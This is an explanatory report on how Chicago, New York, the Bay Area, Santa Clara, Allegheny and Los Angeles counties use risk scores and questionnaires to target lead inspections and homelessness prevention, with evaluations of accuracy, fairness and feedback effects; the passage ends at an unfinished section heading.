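Chicago offers residents free kits to test their tap water for lead, so the results come from households that chose to test. Huynh, Chin and Kiang (2024), in *Estimated Childhood Lead Exposure From Drinking Water in Chicago*, used 38,385 of these tests, covering 36% of the city's residential blocks, to train a model to estimate the risk for the rest. The model's AUC was 0.81. They counted a block as contaminated if at least half of its tests found 1 part per billion or more after the tap had run for two minutes. By this standard, an estimated 129,000 children under six, or 68%, were exposed to contaminated water.

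The homes most likely to have lead in their water were less likely to have been tested. The table shows how the odds changed with each 10-percentage-point increase in a group's share of a block's population.

| Group | Odds that the block had a test | Odds of contaminated water |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3% lower | 4% higher |
| Hispanic | 6% lower | 11% higher |
| White | 24% higher | 5% lower |

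The testing figures adjust for each block's estimated risk, so differences in that risk don't explain the gap. The study's estimates for untested blocks depend on an assumption like the blood model's, that tested and untested places with similar characteristics have similar risks.

Lead in the pipes doesn't necessarily end up in a child's blood. In a city survey, 32% of white respondents mainly drank unfiltered tap water, compared with 14% of Black and 12% of Hispanic respondents. Taking this into account, Huynh and colleagues estimated that the water raises average blood lead by about 15% among white children, 13% among Hispanic children and 10% among Black children. The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap, and the calculation leaves out any lead in filtered or bottled water. But the group with the most contaminated water may not be the one that drinks the most lead, so a water test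 is an imperfect proxy for harm.

### What happened to the scores

The health department tried the model with families from October 2016 to September 2017. According to Levitt, it had planned to do 30 inspections a month for a year. Staff wrote to and phoned 478 higher-risk WIC households with babies under 12 months, but completed only 27 inspections. Families were much more willing to accept an inspection after a child's blood test showed high lead, and 58% did so.

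Inspectors found paint hazards in 20 of the 27 homes, or 74%. The researchers estimated that 57% of homes in the WIC group had such hazards, but with so few inspections the difference could be due to chance. Three inspections were at a different address from the one the model had scored, because the family had moved or the data were wrong.

Potash and colleagues write that inspecting the homes of the top 5% could prevent 16.2% of cases. That would require every family to accept and every inspection to work. At the pilot's acceptance rate of about 6%, inspectors would have reached two or three of the 271 children with high lead levels. The benefit of repairs is uncertain too. The researchers cite a randomized trial in Cincinnati in which work on homes didn't significantly reduce blood lead overall, though it did among Black children, who were at higher risk.

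The city also tried to reach families through their doctors. The City of Chicago's *Lead Safe API Terms of Service* describes a service that sends clinics risk scores for pregnant patients and infants under one. A doctor who sees a high score can order an early blood test or request a home inspection. A project team presentation hosted by NCHH, a healthy-housing organization, lists four health centers in the AllianceChicago network as partners. It also describes a letter campaign based on the model, in which better wording raised the response rate by half, but only to 2%.

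*Turning Primary Care EHRs Into Public Health Assets* (Borfitz, 2019) reported that, as of May 2019, the clinic tool had run only on test patients' data. In September 2020, Ghani said that the health department had started a program based on the model and that Chicago hospitals were in the process of doing the same. The department's 2023 report describes inspections that begin with a child's high blood test and doesn't mention the model. The city's documentation for clinics gives no usage figures, so it isn't clear how many real patients ever received a score or whether the system still runs. No published trial has measured whether the scores reduced poisonings.

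More recent efforts concentrate on testing. *Illinois to Begin Universal Blood Lead Testing for Children Wednesday* (Wells, 2026) reports that the state was due to begin universal blood testing of children on July 1, 2026. Chicago also plans two years of testing events in six South Side neighborhoods, according to *New Pilot Program to Bring Childhood Lead Testing to Six South Side* (WTTW News, 2026). The statewide rule changes less in Chicago than elsewhere, because the state already classed every zip code in the city as high-risk and expected doctors to test every child. But Abbasi and colleagues found that only 62.6% of the city's children were tested by age two.

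## Scoring applicants for homelessness prevention in New York City and the Bay Area

Few Chicago families accepted lead inspections they hadn't asked for. Homelessness prevention programs that wait for people to apply avoid this problem, but they have to choose among applicants, most of whom would keep their housing without help. New York City and much of the Bay Area use a points-based questionnaire to make this choice. Applicants supply the answers, so these programs need far less linked administrative data than Chicago's model did.

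### How New York built its questionnaire

New York City started Homebase in 2004 to keep families out of its shelters. The program offers case management, mediation, help finding work and short-term emergency money. Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-driven Strategies for Reducing Homelessness* cites a randomized trial in which Homebase cut shelter applications by nearly half. At first, intake workers relied largely on their own experience to decide which applicants to serve.

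Marybeth Shinn of Vanderbilt University and colleagues, including city staff, tested those decisions in *A model for targeting prevention services to families at greatest risk* (Shinn, Greer and colleagues, 2012). They took the intake answers of 11,105 families and checked which families entered a shelter over the next three years. They used survival analysis, which estimates how much faster families with a given characteristic enter shelter than otherwise similar families without it. They then simplified the results into 15 items, worth one to three points each.

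Workers had judged 62.4% of the families eligible. Selecting the same share by points would have identified 29% more of the families who entered shelter. The version published in 2013 put the gain at 26% and the reduction in missed families at almost two-thirds, according to Vanderbilt University's announcement, *Preventing homelessness may be a numbers game* (2013). Those two figures imply that the share of shelter entrants identified would have risen from about 70% to about 90%. The announcement adds that workers often passed over the families at highest risk in favor of others who seemed more "worthy."

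The comparison is a little unfair to the workers. They turned some families away for living in the wrong area, which has nothing to do with risk. The families they accepted also got help, which presumably kept some of them out of shelter and made the workers' choices look less accurate. If Homebase halves shelter entries, correcting for this would put the workers' recall at about 82%, still below the questionnaire's.

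### The points and the cutoff

The city began using the questionnaire in June 2012. Families that score at least 7 out of 25 points qualify for full services, and those that score lower typically get one or two visits. *Periodic Evaluations of Risk Assessments* (Mullen, Ghesquiere and colleagues, 2022) retested the questionnaire on 48,450 families with children who applied from 2013 to 2016, and proposed a revision. Most of the researchers, though not Shinn, worked for the city. The table gives some of the items.

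| Answer | Original points | Proposed points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | 2 | 2 |
| Child under two | 1 | 1 |
| Eviction notice in the past 90 days | 2 | 2 |
| Not the tenant on record | 1 | 2 |
| Stayed in a shelter as an adult | 3 | 2 |
| Receives public assistance | 2 | Removed |
| Hardship in childhood | 1 or 2 | 1, for foster care only |
| Never had a lease or mortgage | Not asked | 1 |
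| Had and lost a federal rent voucher | Not asked | 2 |
| Past or current drug or alcohol treatment | Not asked | 2 |

Suppose an applicant is 24, unemployed and staying with her sister. She has a baby, has moved twice this year and has never had a lease. If nothing else on the list applies, she scores 5 points on the original questionnaire and gets only brief services. She scores 7 on the proposed version, which the researchers paired with a cutoff of 5, so she would qualify for full services.

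Not being the tenant on record was the strongest predictor in the retest. These families applied for shelter at 2.6 times the rate of otherwise similar families, yet the original questionnaire gave them only one point. Receiving public assistance added two points but did not help predict shelter applications once the other answers were taken into account. Families who had recently come back from a shelter or the street also got a point, although their risk was 27% lower than that of similar families. The researchers think this is because the city had started giving many of them rent subsidies, which suggests that a change in city policy can make a risk factor stop predicting risk.

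In the retest, 11.7% of applicants applied for shelter within two years. The rate was 13.7% among those who scored 7 or more (the questionnaire's precision) and 5.9% among the rest. Recall was 87%, meaning that 87% of the families who later applied for shelter had scored at least 7. Since 74% of all applicants scored that high, picking the same number at random would have caught about 74% of those families. The low cutoff partly explains why the gain over random selection was only about 13 percentage points. A statistical model using the same questions had an AUC of 0.74, so the answers do separate families by risk, but a program that gives full services to three-quarters of applicants makes little use of this. Full services probably also kept some high scorers out of shelter, which would lower the measured precision.

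The proposed version would select fewer families, 67% of applicants, with a precision of 15.2% and a recall of 88%. Although its AUC is almost identical, it would have moved 7,938 applications from full to brief services and 4,150 from brief to full.

The city adopted a revised questionnaire on December 21, 2023. The first version of the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Summary of Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools CY 2023* (2024) omitted the change, and the Department of Social Services added it in March 2024. The entry describes the update as "fresh training data," though the data were seven to ten years old by then, and doesn't give the new points or cutoff. Still, New York has checked its questionnaire more thoroughly than most places. The review *Homelessness prediction models in high-income countries* found 15 studies, of which 14 developed a model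 and only one validated an existing one.

### Caseworkers around the cutoff

In the retest data, Homebase workers overrode the score in 6.1% of applications. Of the 2,790 low-scoring families they moved up to full services, 3.7% later applied for shelter, compared with 25.8% of the 805 high-scoring families they moved down to brief services. Mullen and colleagues suggest that workers predict risk less accurately than the questionnaire.

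The evidence for that is thin, because many overrides weren't predictions. The researchers read the case notes for ten of the families moved down and found that most needed an apartment quickly, which Homebase couldn't provide. Program managers said other families had already applied for shelter and never came back. The families moved up got full services, which may be why so few of them needed shelter.

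Workers may also have influenced the scores. Among the applications, 4,269 scored 6, 10,634 scored 7 and 7,756 scored 8. The jump at 7, the qualifying score for full services, suggests that some workers helped families reach it, perhaps by repeating a question or counting a doubtful answer. Alternatively, families who could see they wouldn't qualify may have left before finishing the interview. If workers did help, a family that got along well with its interviewer could have received full services while a similar family didn't. The study doesn't break down the scores of 6 and 7 by race or language.

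### The Bay Area's shared tool

In 2021 All Home, a regional nonprofit, convened a working group to design a prevention program that several Bay Area governments could share. Another nonprofit, Bay Area Community Services, built the website where people apply. In *Serving Highest Needs* (2026), Klingmann and Gross analyzed the website's data for California Policy Lab. All Home paid for their work.

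Applicants must live in the area, and they usually must have an income no higher than half the local median and report a recent hardship. They then answer 14 to 20 questions about risk and get points for circumstances such as living without a lease, having a disability, or having a child or an older person in the household. Those who score above the local cutoff get priority, as does anyone who reports having been homeless in the past two years. Caseworkers then contact them, check their documents and decide how much to pay, usually to the landlord.

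Each program sets its cutoff according to its budget. When San Francisco raised its cutoff from 8 to 10 in September 2023, the share of applicants with priority fell from 73% to 60%. Solano and Sonoma counties set theirs at 11 or 12 and gave priority to about 40%. The questions also differ slightly. San Francisco gives points to people who say they have been pressured to move out, while the other programs require a late-rent notice or an eviction case. A tenant whose landlord has made only spoken threats could therefore score higher in San Francisco than in Oakland.

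Between May 2021 and July 2025, the six programs received 54,769 applications from people who met the basic eligibility rules. They gave priority to 33,266 and had paid 18,075 of those (33% of all applicants) by March 2026. Another 5,941 people received money without reaching the cutoff for priority, mostly in San Francisco during the pandemic. San Francisco accounts for 78% of applications, so the regional averages largely describe that city.

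### Who applies, who gets priority and who is paid

Klingmann and Gross compared applicants with "vulnerable renters" in census survey data, defined as households that have incomes of no more than half the area median and spend over half their income on rent. In each cell below, the first figure is the group's share of applicants and the second is its share of vulnerable renters. The total includes Napa County, which ran a small program in 2023.

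| Program | Black | Hispanic or Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 34% / 11% | 28% / 20% | 20% / 42% | 17% / 31% |
| Oakland | 67% / 37% | 20% / 24% | 7% / 24% | 3% / 18% |
| Contra Costa County | 63% / 23% | 20% / 31% | 11% / 36% | 2% / 15% |
| Solano County | 59% / 29% | 20% / 28% | 15% / 36% | 3% / 10% |
| Sonoma County | 8% / 5% | 38% / 34% | 40% / 59% | 4% / 6% |
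| All six programs | 39% / 21% | 27% / 27% | 19% / 38% | 14% / 18% |

Some groups are more underrepresented in parts of the Bay Area than in the region as a whole. Asian people make up 14% of applicants and 18% of vulnerable renters across the region. But in Oakland their share of applicants is a sixth of their share of vulnerable renters, and in San Francisco it is little more than half. The regional gap is smaller because San Francisco, which has the most Asian applicants, also supplies most of the applications. Hispanic people's share of applicants matches their share of vulnerable renters across the region, but they are underrepresented in Oakland and in Contra Costa and Solano counties.

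Applicants also differ from vulnerable renters in age and family type. People aged 62 or older head 30% of vulnerable renter households but make up 15% of applicants. Households with children are 30% of vulnerable renters and 39% of applicants.

These gaps don't prove that the programs fail to reach people. The census survey doesn't record past homelessness, which is one of the best predictors of future homelessness, and it identifies a household by the person whose name is on the lease. Someone sleeping on a cousin's couch can apply for help but doesn't count as a vulnerable renter. Klingmann and Gross point out that Black people in the United States are about five times as likely as white people to experience homelessness, so a large share of Black applicants may be proportionate to their risk. Asian applicants were slightly less likely than others to have been homeless recently. This could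 mean that Asian renters need the program less, or that those in trouble face barriers to applying, such as language, stigma or fear of immigration enforcement. Comparing applicants with the people who later enter shelters would help to separate these explanations.

Priority went to 67% of Black applicants, compared with 49% of Asian applicants and about 60% of white, Hispanic and Indigenous applicants. Part of the difference comes from the automatic rule, since 28% of Black applicants had been homeless in the past two years. Children add points, and 66% of applicants with children got priority, compared with 58% of those without. But most homeless adults in the country don't have children with them, so it is worth checking those points against what happens to applicants later.

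The analysis doesn't include data on which applicants became homeless, so it can't show whether the score is calibrated across racial groups. California Policy Lab is now studying how much the programs reduce homelessness.

The last stage, payment, changes the differences between groups less. Programs paid 60% of Hispanic applicants who had priority and 47% of white ones, compared with 54% overall. Counting both stages, 37% to 38% of Black applicants, Hispanic applicants and families with children received money, compared with 33% of all applicants. Klingmann and Gross put adults aged 18 to 24 in the same range, but they also report that 75% of these adults got priority and that programs paid 44% of those, which works out to 33%.

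Some of the people most at risk of homelessness dropped out at this stage. In Oakland, programs paid 37% of priority applicants who had recently been homeless and 55% of the others. Across the region, the 96 people with the highest scores were also less likely to be paid. Some may have lost their housing before a caseworker reached them, and people in crisis can be hard to contact.

### Testing the payments in Santa Clara County

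Neither the New York retest nor the Bay Area analysis used random assignment, but a study in Santa Clara County did. The county has run a similar program since 2017 with its own questionnaire, a prevention version of the VI-SPDAT, an interview for ranking homeless people for housing. Scores range from 0 to 29. Everyone above 13 was eligible for money, and nobody below 8 was. There wasn't enough money for everyone who scored from 8 to 13, so Phillips and Sullivan (2023), in *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?*, had a computer choose among them by lottery.

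Of 6,794 people who asked for help between July 2019 and December 2020, 3,039 scored from 8 to 13. The researchers left out people who might get help elsewhere, came after the month's money had run out or declined to take part, which left 1,263. The main results cover people who enrolled before March 2020.

Winning the lottery didn't guarantee a payment, because the tenant had to document the debt and the landlord had to cooperate. Within three months, 68% of the winners had received assistance, as had 12% of the others through other programs. The winners received $1,898 more on average. Both groups could get case management and other services, so the trial isolates the effect of offering money.

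Within six months, 0.9% of the people offered money and 4.1% of the control group had become homeless. After adjusting for when and where people applied, Phillips and Sullivan put the reduction at 3.8 percentage points, or about one case prevented for every 26 people offered money. At 12 months the reduction was 5.1 points, from a control rate of 7.2%. Among people who enrolled from March to December 2020, only 1.2% of the control group became homeless, probably because of eviction bans and emergency aid, and the researchers couldn't detect an effect.

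The researchers count people as homeless only if they used a shelter or other homeless services, so they miss unrecorded cases and people who moved in with relatives or left the county. Change-of-address data were too imprecise to show whether the payments prevented such moves.

Phillips and Sullivan estimate benefits of $2.47 for each net dollar of public money. More than half of the benefits come from an expected fall in violent crime, which they extrapolated from earlier research. The benefits still exceed the cost if they leave out either the fall in crime or the value of the money to recipients, but not if they leave out both.

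The trial provides good evidence for the payments but much less evidence about the score. Everyone who scored above 13 could get help, so there was no comparison group to show how many of them would have become homeless without it. The researchers used applicants' other characteristics to predict a six-month risk of homelessness of 3.9% for this group and 2.2% for people who scored from 8 to 13. By that estimate, even the high scorers were very likely to stay housed for six months without help.

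California wants to build on this program. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1924, which requires a state council to set measurable prevention goals and write an action plan by July 1, 2028, according to the Mountain View Voice's *State homeless prevention plan modeled on Santa Clara County* (2026). The law doesn't fund any programs, so cities and counties may have to pay for them. The Mountain View Voice also reports that neighboring San Mateo County gives emergency aid without screening for risk and plans a second program that does screen. If the county runs both and tracks the results, it could help show how much the screening adds.

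### People who never apply

Homebase's recall of 87% covers only families who applied. If half of the families who turn to the city's shelters never contact Homebase first, the questionnaire selects fewer than 44% of the families who need help. Even a perfectly fair questionnaire would not help families who never apply. The Government Performance Lab's *Key Questions in Homelessness Prevention* (2026) reports that people who work on these programs also worry that services may underserve some groups if people have to ask for help.

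Some evidence suggests that the families who seek help aren't the ones at highest risk of homelessness. The Furman Center (2017) used algorithms to identify high-risk families in New York, and those at highest risk applied for shelter considerably more often than Homebase clients would have without help. *Predicting Family Homelessness Using Machine Learning* simulated a version of Homebase that found families this way and contacted the same number. In the simulation, precision rose from 19% to 35%, and the program prevented almost 1,000 more shelter entries over two years. The gain would be smaller if few families accepted help.

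Asking applicants questions can reveal things that agency records don't, though, such as an argument with the relative an applicant is staying with. Mullen and colleagues cite an Australian study in which this kind of private information often predicted homelessness better than public information did.

But applicants have to be willing to share this information. The Homebase questionnaire gives nearly all its points for admitting to some kind of trouble, so a parent who doesn't trust the interviewer will tend to get a lower score and less help. Parents have an obvious reason not to disclose contact with child protective services. Homebase staff disliked asking people who had come for help with housing about childhood abuse, which is partly why the proposed version drops that question. It adds one about drug or alcohol treatment, which only 1% to 2% of applicants reported. Some people who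 said they had been treated also said they had never used drugs or alcohol, so the answers may not be reliable.

An applicant's language can affect every step. Of the Homebase applicants in the retest, 86.4% spoke English, 12.6% spoke Spanish and 1% spoke another language. In the Santa Clara trial, the payments had a smaller effect on people who had trouble with English, but the trial was too small to show such differences reliably. Some people in the Bay Area fill in the online form without an interviewer, but others get help from a community group, and how well they do may depend on who helps them.

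New York could test for some of this with data it already has. If Spanish speakers tend to understate their troubles, they should apply for shelter more often than English speakers with the same score, at least among families who got the same services. Mullen and colleagues had the scores, languages, races and later shelter applications of tens of thousands of families, but they published accuracy figures only for all families combined. They wrote that before adopting a revised questionnaire, Homebase would consider whether scoring might be biased. The city's register entry for the revision doesn't mention whether Homebase did.

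## Finding tenants before eviction in New York City and Pittsburgh

Housing court records can identify tenants who never contact Homebase. When a landlord files for eviction, the court receives the tenant's name and address before the tenant has to leave. Complaints about a building, such as a lack of heat, can be an even earlier sign of trouble. New York City has used records like these to choose which homes to visit. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has tested a model that starts from eviction filings to choose whose rent to pay.

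An eviction filing is still a weak predictor of homelessness. In the Furman Center's New York data, less than 1% of low-income families stayed in a shelter in a given year. Among people facing eviction in Allegheny County, about 2% use homelessness services within 12 months.

### Sending workers to buildings in New York

In 2014 the SumAll Foundation, a nonprofit that analyzes data for social programs, was working with New York City's Department of Homeless Services on a map of buildings where evictions seemed likely to end in homelessness. Social workers could use the map to decide which homes to visit, and leave information there about legal help and housing programs. GCN, a news site about government technology, reported that February that the model behind the map was still being tested, and gave no figures for its accuracy. No tool in the city's 2025 register matches the description,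 so the city doesn't seem to use it today.

The next attempt was to find landlords who harass their tenants. About a million apartments in the city were rent-stabilized, which means the city limits their yearly rent increases. At the time, a landlord could often charge the market rent once a tenant left, so some tried to drive tenants out by ignoring repairs or turning off the heat. In 2015 the city created the Tenant Support Unit, part of the Public Engagement Unit, to visit tenants without waiting for them to complain. The unit had to decide where to go first, because its outreach areas had over 6,000 buildings and 140,000 tenants (Johnson, Ye and colleagues, 2019, *Using Machine Learning to Target Assistance*).

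Johnson, Ye, Rayid Ghani, who helped run the Chicago lead study, and others built a model to rank the buildings. Data Science for Social Good's *Proactive Outreach to Reduce Harassment of NYC Rental Housing Tenants* lists the data: the unit's outreach attempts and their results, landlords' past violations, census figures, and calls to 311, the city's complaint line. The team tried more than 800 models. The best used gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects errors in the earlier ones.

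*Using machine learning to help vulnerable tenants in New York city* (Ye and colleagues, 2019) estimates that, with the same resources, the model could find 59% more buildings where tenants face harassment than the unit's existing method. Johnson and colleagues put the gain at over 1,000 cases for the same number of visits. Both figures are estimates from past data, and the unit had results only for places its workers had already visited.

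The model flagged buildings both in fast-changing neighborhoods, where landlords had the most to gain from new tenants, and in neighborhoods with long-standing poverty. Johnson and colleagues take this as a sign that the ranking is equitable. This pattern is encouraging, but a model could flag buildings in both kinds of neighborhood and still miss a larger share of harassed tenants in one racial group than in another.

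In *Tackling Tenant Harassment in New York City*, Copeny, Fu and colleagues first planned to list the riskiest buildings in each borough. After following the workers around, they switched to clusters of risky buildings, because the top two on a list might be far apart and workers would have spent much of the day traveling. Clustering saves time but probably moves isolated risky buildings down the list. It may also favor the Bronx, where workers found many at-risk tenants in large buildings, over Brooklyn, where the buildings were smaller.

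It isn't clear whether the unit ever used this model routinely. Data Science for Social Good stated only a plan, writing that the unit "will use the results." The unit still knocks on doors in all five boroughs, according to the New York City Public Engagement Unit's *About the Tenant Support Unit*. The city's register lists a Tenant Harassment Risk Model, but the housing department built it, and it came into use only in 2025.

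New York City did use a simpler list, which the Mayor's Office of Data Analytics made for a separate task force of building inspectors that also began in 2015. The city had no data on harassment, so the analysts used a proxy, the loss of rent-stabilized apartments. They checked which events tended to come before a loss and found, for example, that buildings with recent asbestos complaints were five times as likely to lose such apartments as the average rent-stabilized building. Every two or three months they sent the task force a new list of buildings with at least one warning sign. Inspectors used it mainly to find extra addresses near places that officials or community groups had recommended.

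The evidence that this list worked is anecdotal. Tenants can also leave for their own reasons, so the proxy includes some buildings where nobody did anything wrong. Deena Patel, one of the analysts, said in Gizmodo's *The Algorithm That Could Save Vulnerable New Yorkers From Being Forced Out* that the team was comfortable with this because a mistake meant only that inspectors visited a building and found no problems.

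The City of San Francisco (2023) describes a weekly alert that flags unusual clusters of eviction notices. Reviewers read the paper files to remove false positives before community groups visit the remaining buildings.

### How earlier visits affect the next list

A model that learns from workers' visits can predict more harassment in a neighborhood just because workers went there more often. Suppose two neighborhoods, East and West, have 100 buildings each, and landlords are harassing tenants in 20 buildings in each neighborhood. The workers know East better, so they visit 50 buildings there and 10 in West. In each neighborhood, they find harassment in a fifth of the buildings they visit, so they record 10 cases in East and 2 in West.

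| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings with harassment | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Buildings visited in year one | 50 | 10 |
| Cases found | 10 | 2 |
| Apparent rate, counting unvisited buildings as safe | 10% | 2% |
| Visits in year two, following the scores | 60 | 0 |
| Cases found in year two | about 12 | 0 |

If analysts count the unvisited buildings as safe, East appears to have five times as much harassment as West. A model trained on these records scores buildings in East higher, and workers who follow the ranking strictly make all 60 of the next year's visits there. They find about 12 cases, which looks like a success. But they find none in West because they don't visit it, so West looks even safer when the analysts retrain the model.

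Training the model only on visited buildings largely fixes this problem, because the rate per visit is the same in both places. But the model then learns from only 10 examples from West and gets no new ones after the second year.

Relying on complaints can reintroduce the bias. The Tenant Support Unit teaches tenants their rights, so people in a building it has visited may become more likely to call 311 about later problems, and those calls can raise the building's score. A building can also appear to have few problems because its tenants are afraid of the landlord or don't know that they can complain. Copeny and colleagues went to New York partly to learn when tenants might be too nervous to report a problem.

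A city can limit the feedback by sending workers to some buildings chosen at random and comparing how often they find harassment there with how often they find it in the buildings the model picks. It also has to record the visits that found nothing. According to Gizmodo, many inspectors worked on paper and their findings never went back into the model behind the inspectors' list. That kept the model from reinforcing their habits, but also from learning from its mistakes. The 2025 model may avoid part of the problem, because the register doesn't list the unit's own visits among its data. But the complaints and violations it uses still depend on who calls and where inspectors go.

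### Choosing whose rent to pay in Pittsburgh

An Allegheny County tenant with an eviction notice can call a county helpline and ask for rental assistance. Those who pass a first check join a waiting list, and a social worker considers them in the order they applied. By the time their turn comes, many have lost their home or owe much more rent. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues worked with the county on a model that would let it contact tenants before they call (*Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, 2024).

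The model scores people who have had an eviction case in the past four months and aren't already homeless, whether or not they have asked for help. On January 1, 2019, 4,036 people met these criteria. The researchers used the county's data warehouse to link court records to each person's history of benefits, shelter stays, mental health care, emergency room visits and child-welfare contacts, and created about 7,000 variables from these records. The predicted outcome is any recorded use of homelessness services in the next 12 months. The high-risk list has 100 names because the county can help about that many people a month.

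The table shows average results from tests on past data, leaving out the pandemic eviction ban.

| How the 100 people are chosen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% | 2% |
| Longest wait since a court order allowed the eviction | 3% | 3% |
| Most recent use of homelessness services | 15% | 17% |
| Best models (random forest and logistic regression) | 20% | 22% |

The second row approximates first-come, first-served payment, though unlike the real waiting list, it includes tenants who never applied. The models found about seven times as many people who became homeless as this approximation did. (The paper's figure is ten times, which matches the comparison with random choice.)

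The county could get most of the improvement without a model. Sorting tenants by how recently they used homelessness services would find 15 people per 100 instead of 3, and the models find 5 more. The rule is easy to explain to tenants and doesn't require mental health records.

Contacting people who haven't applied for help also makes a large difference. In a typical group, about 75 people became homeless within a year, and 50 of them had never asked for help. The random forest's list included 28% of those 50, or about 14 people, and the simple rule's list included 23%. Some of these people would be repeats from earlier months, because an eviction case can keep a tenant in the pool for several months.

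The researchers ignored the eligibility rules for rental assistance, which change often and are poorly documented. Some of the 100 would therefore not qualify.

### Results by race, gender and past homelessness

Vajiac and colleagues judged fairness by recall (the share of tenants at risk whom the list catches), a measure suited to a program that gives people money. They wanted recall to be higher for Black tenants than for white tenants because Black people are 14% of the county's population but were 60% of those who became homeless in the tests. Recall for Black tenants was 1.34 times as high as for white tenants in one of the two best models and 1.14 times as high in the other.

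These ratios can hide how many people the list missed. If everyone who wasn't Black were white, an overall recall of 22% and a ratio of 1.34 would mean that the list missed about 76% of the Black tenants who became homeless and 82% of the white ones.

Much of the racial disparity also arises before the model scores anyone. In January 2019, 55% of the people facing eviction were Black. About 1.8% of these Black tenants became homeless within a year, compared with 1.6% of the others. Choosing more fairly among tenants in court can do little about why so many of them are Black.

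The audit by race may also leave out some of the people the model has the least data on, because the county is more likely to lack a record of race for people who have had little contact with its services.

The models identified a slightly smaller share of the women who became homeless than of the men. Women's recall was 0.9 times men's in the random forest and 0.87 times in the logistic regression, although women were 61% of those who became homeless in the January 2019 group. In the abstract, the researchers describe the system as "fair and equitable across race and gender," which overstates its fairness on gender. They acknowledge in the paper that the county needs to consider this difference further.

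The gap is much wider between people who have been homeless before and those who haven't. The random forest's recall was 55% for the first group and 4% for the second, even though about half of the people who became homeless were homeless for the first time. Under the existing process, over 80% of the people who received rental assistance in September 2021 had never been homeless. Replacing the waiting list with the model would therefore move money from people who have never been homeless to people who have. The researchers are looking into separate models for the two groups.

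### From a background test to a pilot

Tests on old data can make a model look more accurate than it is. Early on, the researchers found that one of the best predictors of homelessness was whether the county had estimated a person's age. The county updated the age field whenever someone used certain services, including after the date of the prediction, so the model was using information it would not have had at the time.

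To rule out such errors, they used the model to list 100 people in September 2022 and left the county to distribute money as usual. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services, about as many as expected. Seventeen of those 22 had neither requested nor received rental assistance. Twelve people on the list received assistance and four of them still used homelessness services, but twelve is far too few to show whether the money helped.

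The researchers also followed an older list for longer to see what happened to the false alarms. Of the 100 people the model picked as of May 2019, 25 became homeless within one year and 32 within four. The other 68 had no recorded homelessness after four years, though the researchers point out that many of them had mental health crises or other serious problems.

Vajiac and colleagues planned a randomized trial in which the current process would choose one set of tenants and the model would choose another. A lottery within each set would decide who was offered payments. The researchers would then compare the lottery losers in the two sets to see which method finds tenants at higher risk, and compare winners with losers within each set to see how much the payments help.

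A lottery would deny money to some applicants who would otherwise have received it, so the researchers suggested instead using people who happen to call when the money has run out as the comparison group. An earlier Chicago study did this and found that people who called when funds were available were 76% less likely to become homeless in the next six months. In 2024 the researchers were still discussing the design with the county.

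The county has since run a pilot, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*. Katy Collins, the human services department's chief analytics officer, reported that many of the people who got help were still housed. Many would probably have stayed housed without the payments, since 78 of the 100 people on the 2022 list stayed out of homelessness services and only eight of those 78 had received rental assistance. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *2024 Accomplishments* (2025) covers eviction mediation and rental aid but doesn't mention the model, and no results from the planned trial seem to be public.

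The pilot has also raised doubts about paying the people with the highest scores. Erin Dalton, the department's director, told Data-Smart City Solutions that these tenants probably need more than money, while financial help is often enough for families with children. The county is now using the model partly to learn which tenants benefit from a payment.

### Scoring buildings or scoring people

Scoring buildings takes much less personal data than scoring individual tenants. Violations, complaints and sales are recorded by address, so New York can rank buildings without looking at anyone's psychiatric history. Scoring buildings also makes sense when the landlord is the problem, because the landlord's conduct can affect every tenant in the building. A worker who knocks on every door can also meet subtenants who don't appear in any agency's files.

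New York's model scores buildings, so a worker can't use it to identify which tenants have no savings and nowhere else to go. Allegheny County's model, which covers Pittsburgh, is meant to do that, at least for tenants with a long history of county services. The published gains don't show which approach works better, because the New York model predicts harassment and the Pittsburgh one predicts homelessness.

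Risk scores for people also have a feedback problem. If a payment keeps a tenant out of a shelter, the tenant appears in the records as a high-risk person who stayed housed, and a model retrained on those records may rank similar tenants lower. Analysts can partly correct for this if they know which tenants received payments.

Eviction records also leave out people who lose their housing without a court case. Someone who rents a room for cash or sleeps on a cousin's couch may have to leave after an argument. A landlord may illegally change the locks or frighten a tenant into leaving before any case is filed. These people can be at high risk, as the Homebase retest found for applicants who weren't the tenant on record. A model that starts with eviction filings will miss many of them, even if it treats the tenants it scores fairly.

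Allegheny County's outcome data can miss such people a second time if they never use a homelessness service. Vajiac and colleagues think most homeless people in the county eventually use one, especially in winter. They cite a one-day count in which 83% of homeless people were in shelters, though such a count can easily miss people sleeping in cars.

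## Calling people predicted to become homeless in Los Angeles County

Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit starts from health records instead of eviction filings, so it can find people who never appear in housing court. According to the Los Angeles Times, a stranger phoned Jocelyn Escanuela to say that the county had selected her for a $6,000 grant and someone to help her through her "crisis." Escanuela hadn't asked for help, and the call sounded like a scam. But her family was fighting an eviction, and she was afraid of becoming homeless again, as she had been in childhood.

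Moran reports in *L.A. County fends off homelessness with an assist from A.I* that the county has no access to eviction data, so the eviction case can't have put her on the list. Neither Escanuela nor Dana Vanderford, who runs the unit, knows which of her records did.

### Who gets a score

The model scores people aged 25 and over who have recently used the county's health or mental health services and seem stably housed. Their records come from the county's Information Hub, which links data from 11 agencies from 2010 onward. Moran reports that the California Policy Lab adds an index of how deprived each neighborhood is.

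The lab trained the model on people who used county health or mental health services in 2018 and 2019, checking who had a record of homelessness in the next 18 months, according to Route Fifty's *Can AI help government prevent homelessness?* (2024). Most of these records probably come from the benefits office. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,620 people whose names the unit received in 2022 and early 2023. Benefits records marked 25.8% of them as homeless between 7 and 18 months later, but only 4.9% entered a shelter or met a street outreach team within the 18 months. Giving a county office as a home address is one sign of homelessness in the benefits data.

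The high-risk list, with about 10,000 names, includes about a tenth of the people scored and a little over a third of those who become homeless. (Route Fifty reports that the list came from a test sample of about 47,000 people. If so, it would have caught about three-quarters of the cases, which doesn't fit the lab's own error rates.)

The scores seem to have stayed reasonably accurate after the tests on old data. The 1,620 people had an average score of about 28 out of 100, and 29% had a record of homelessness within 18 months, even though about a fifth of them had enrolled in the program.

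### The call and the casework

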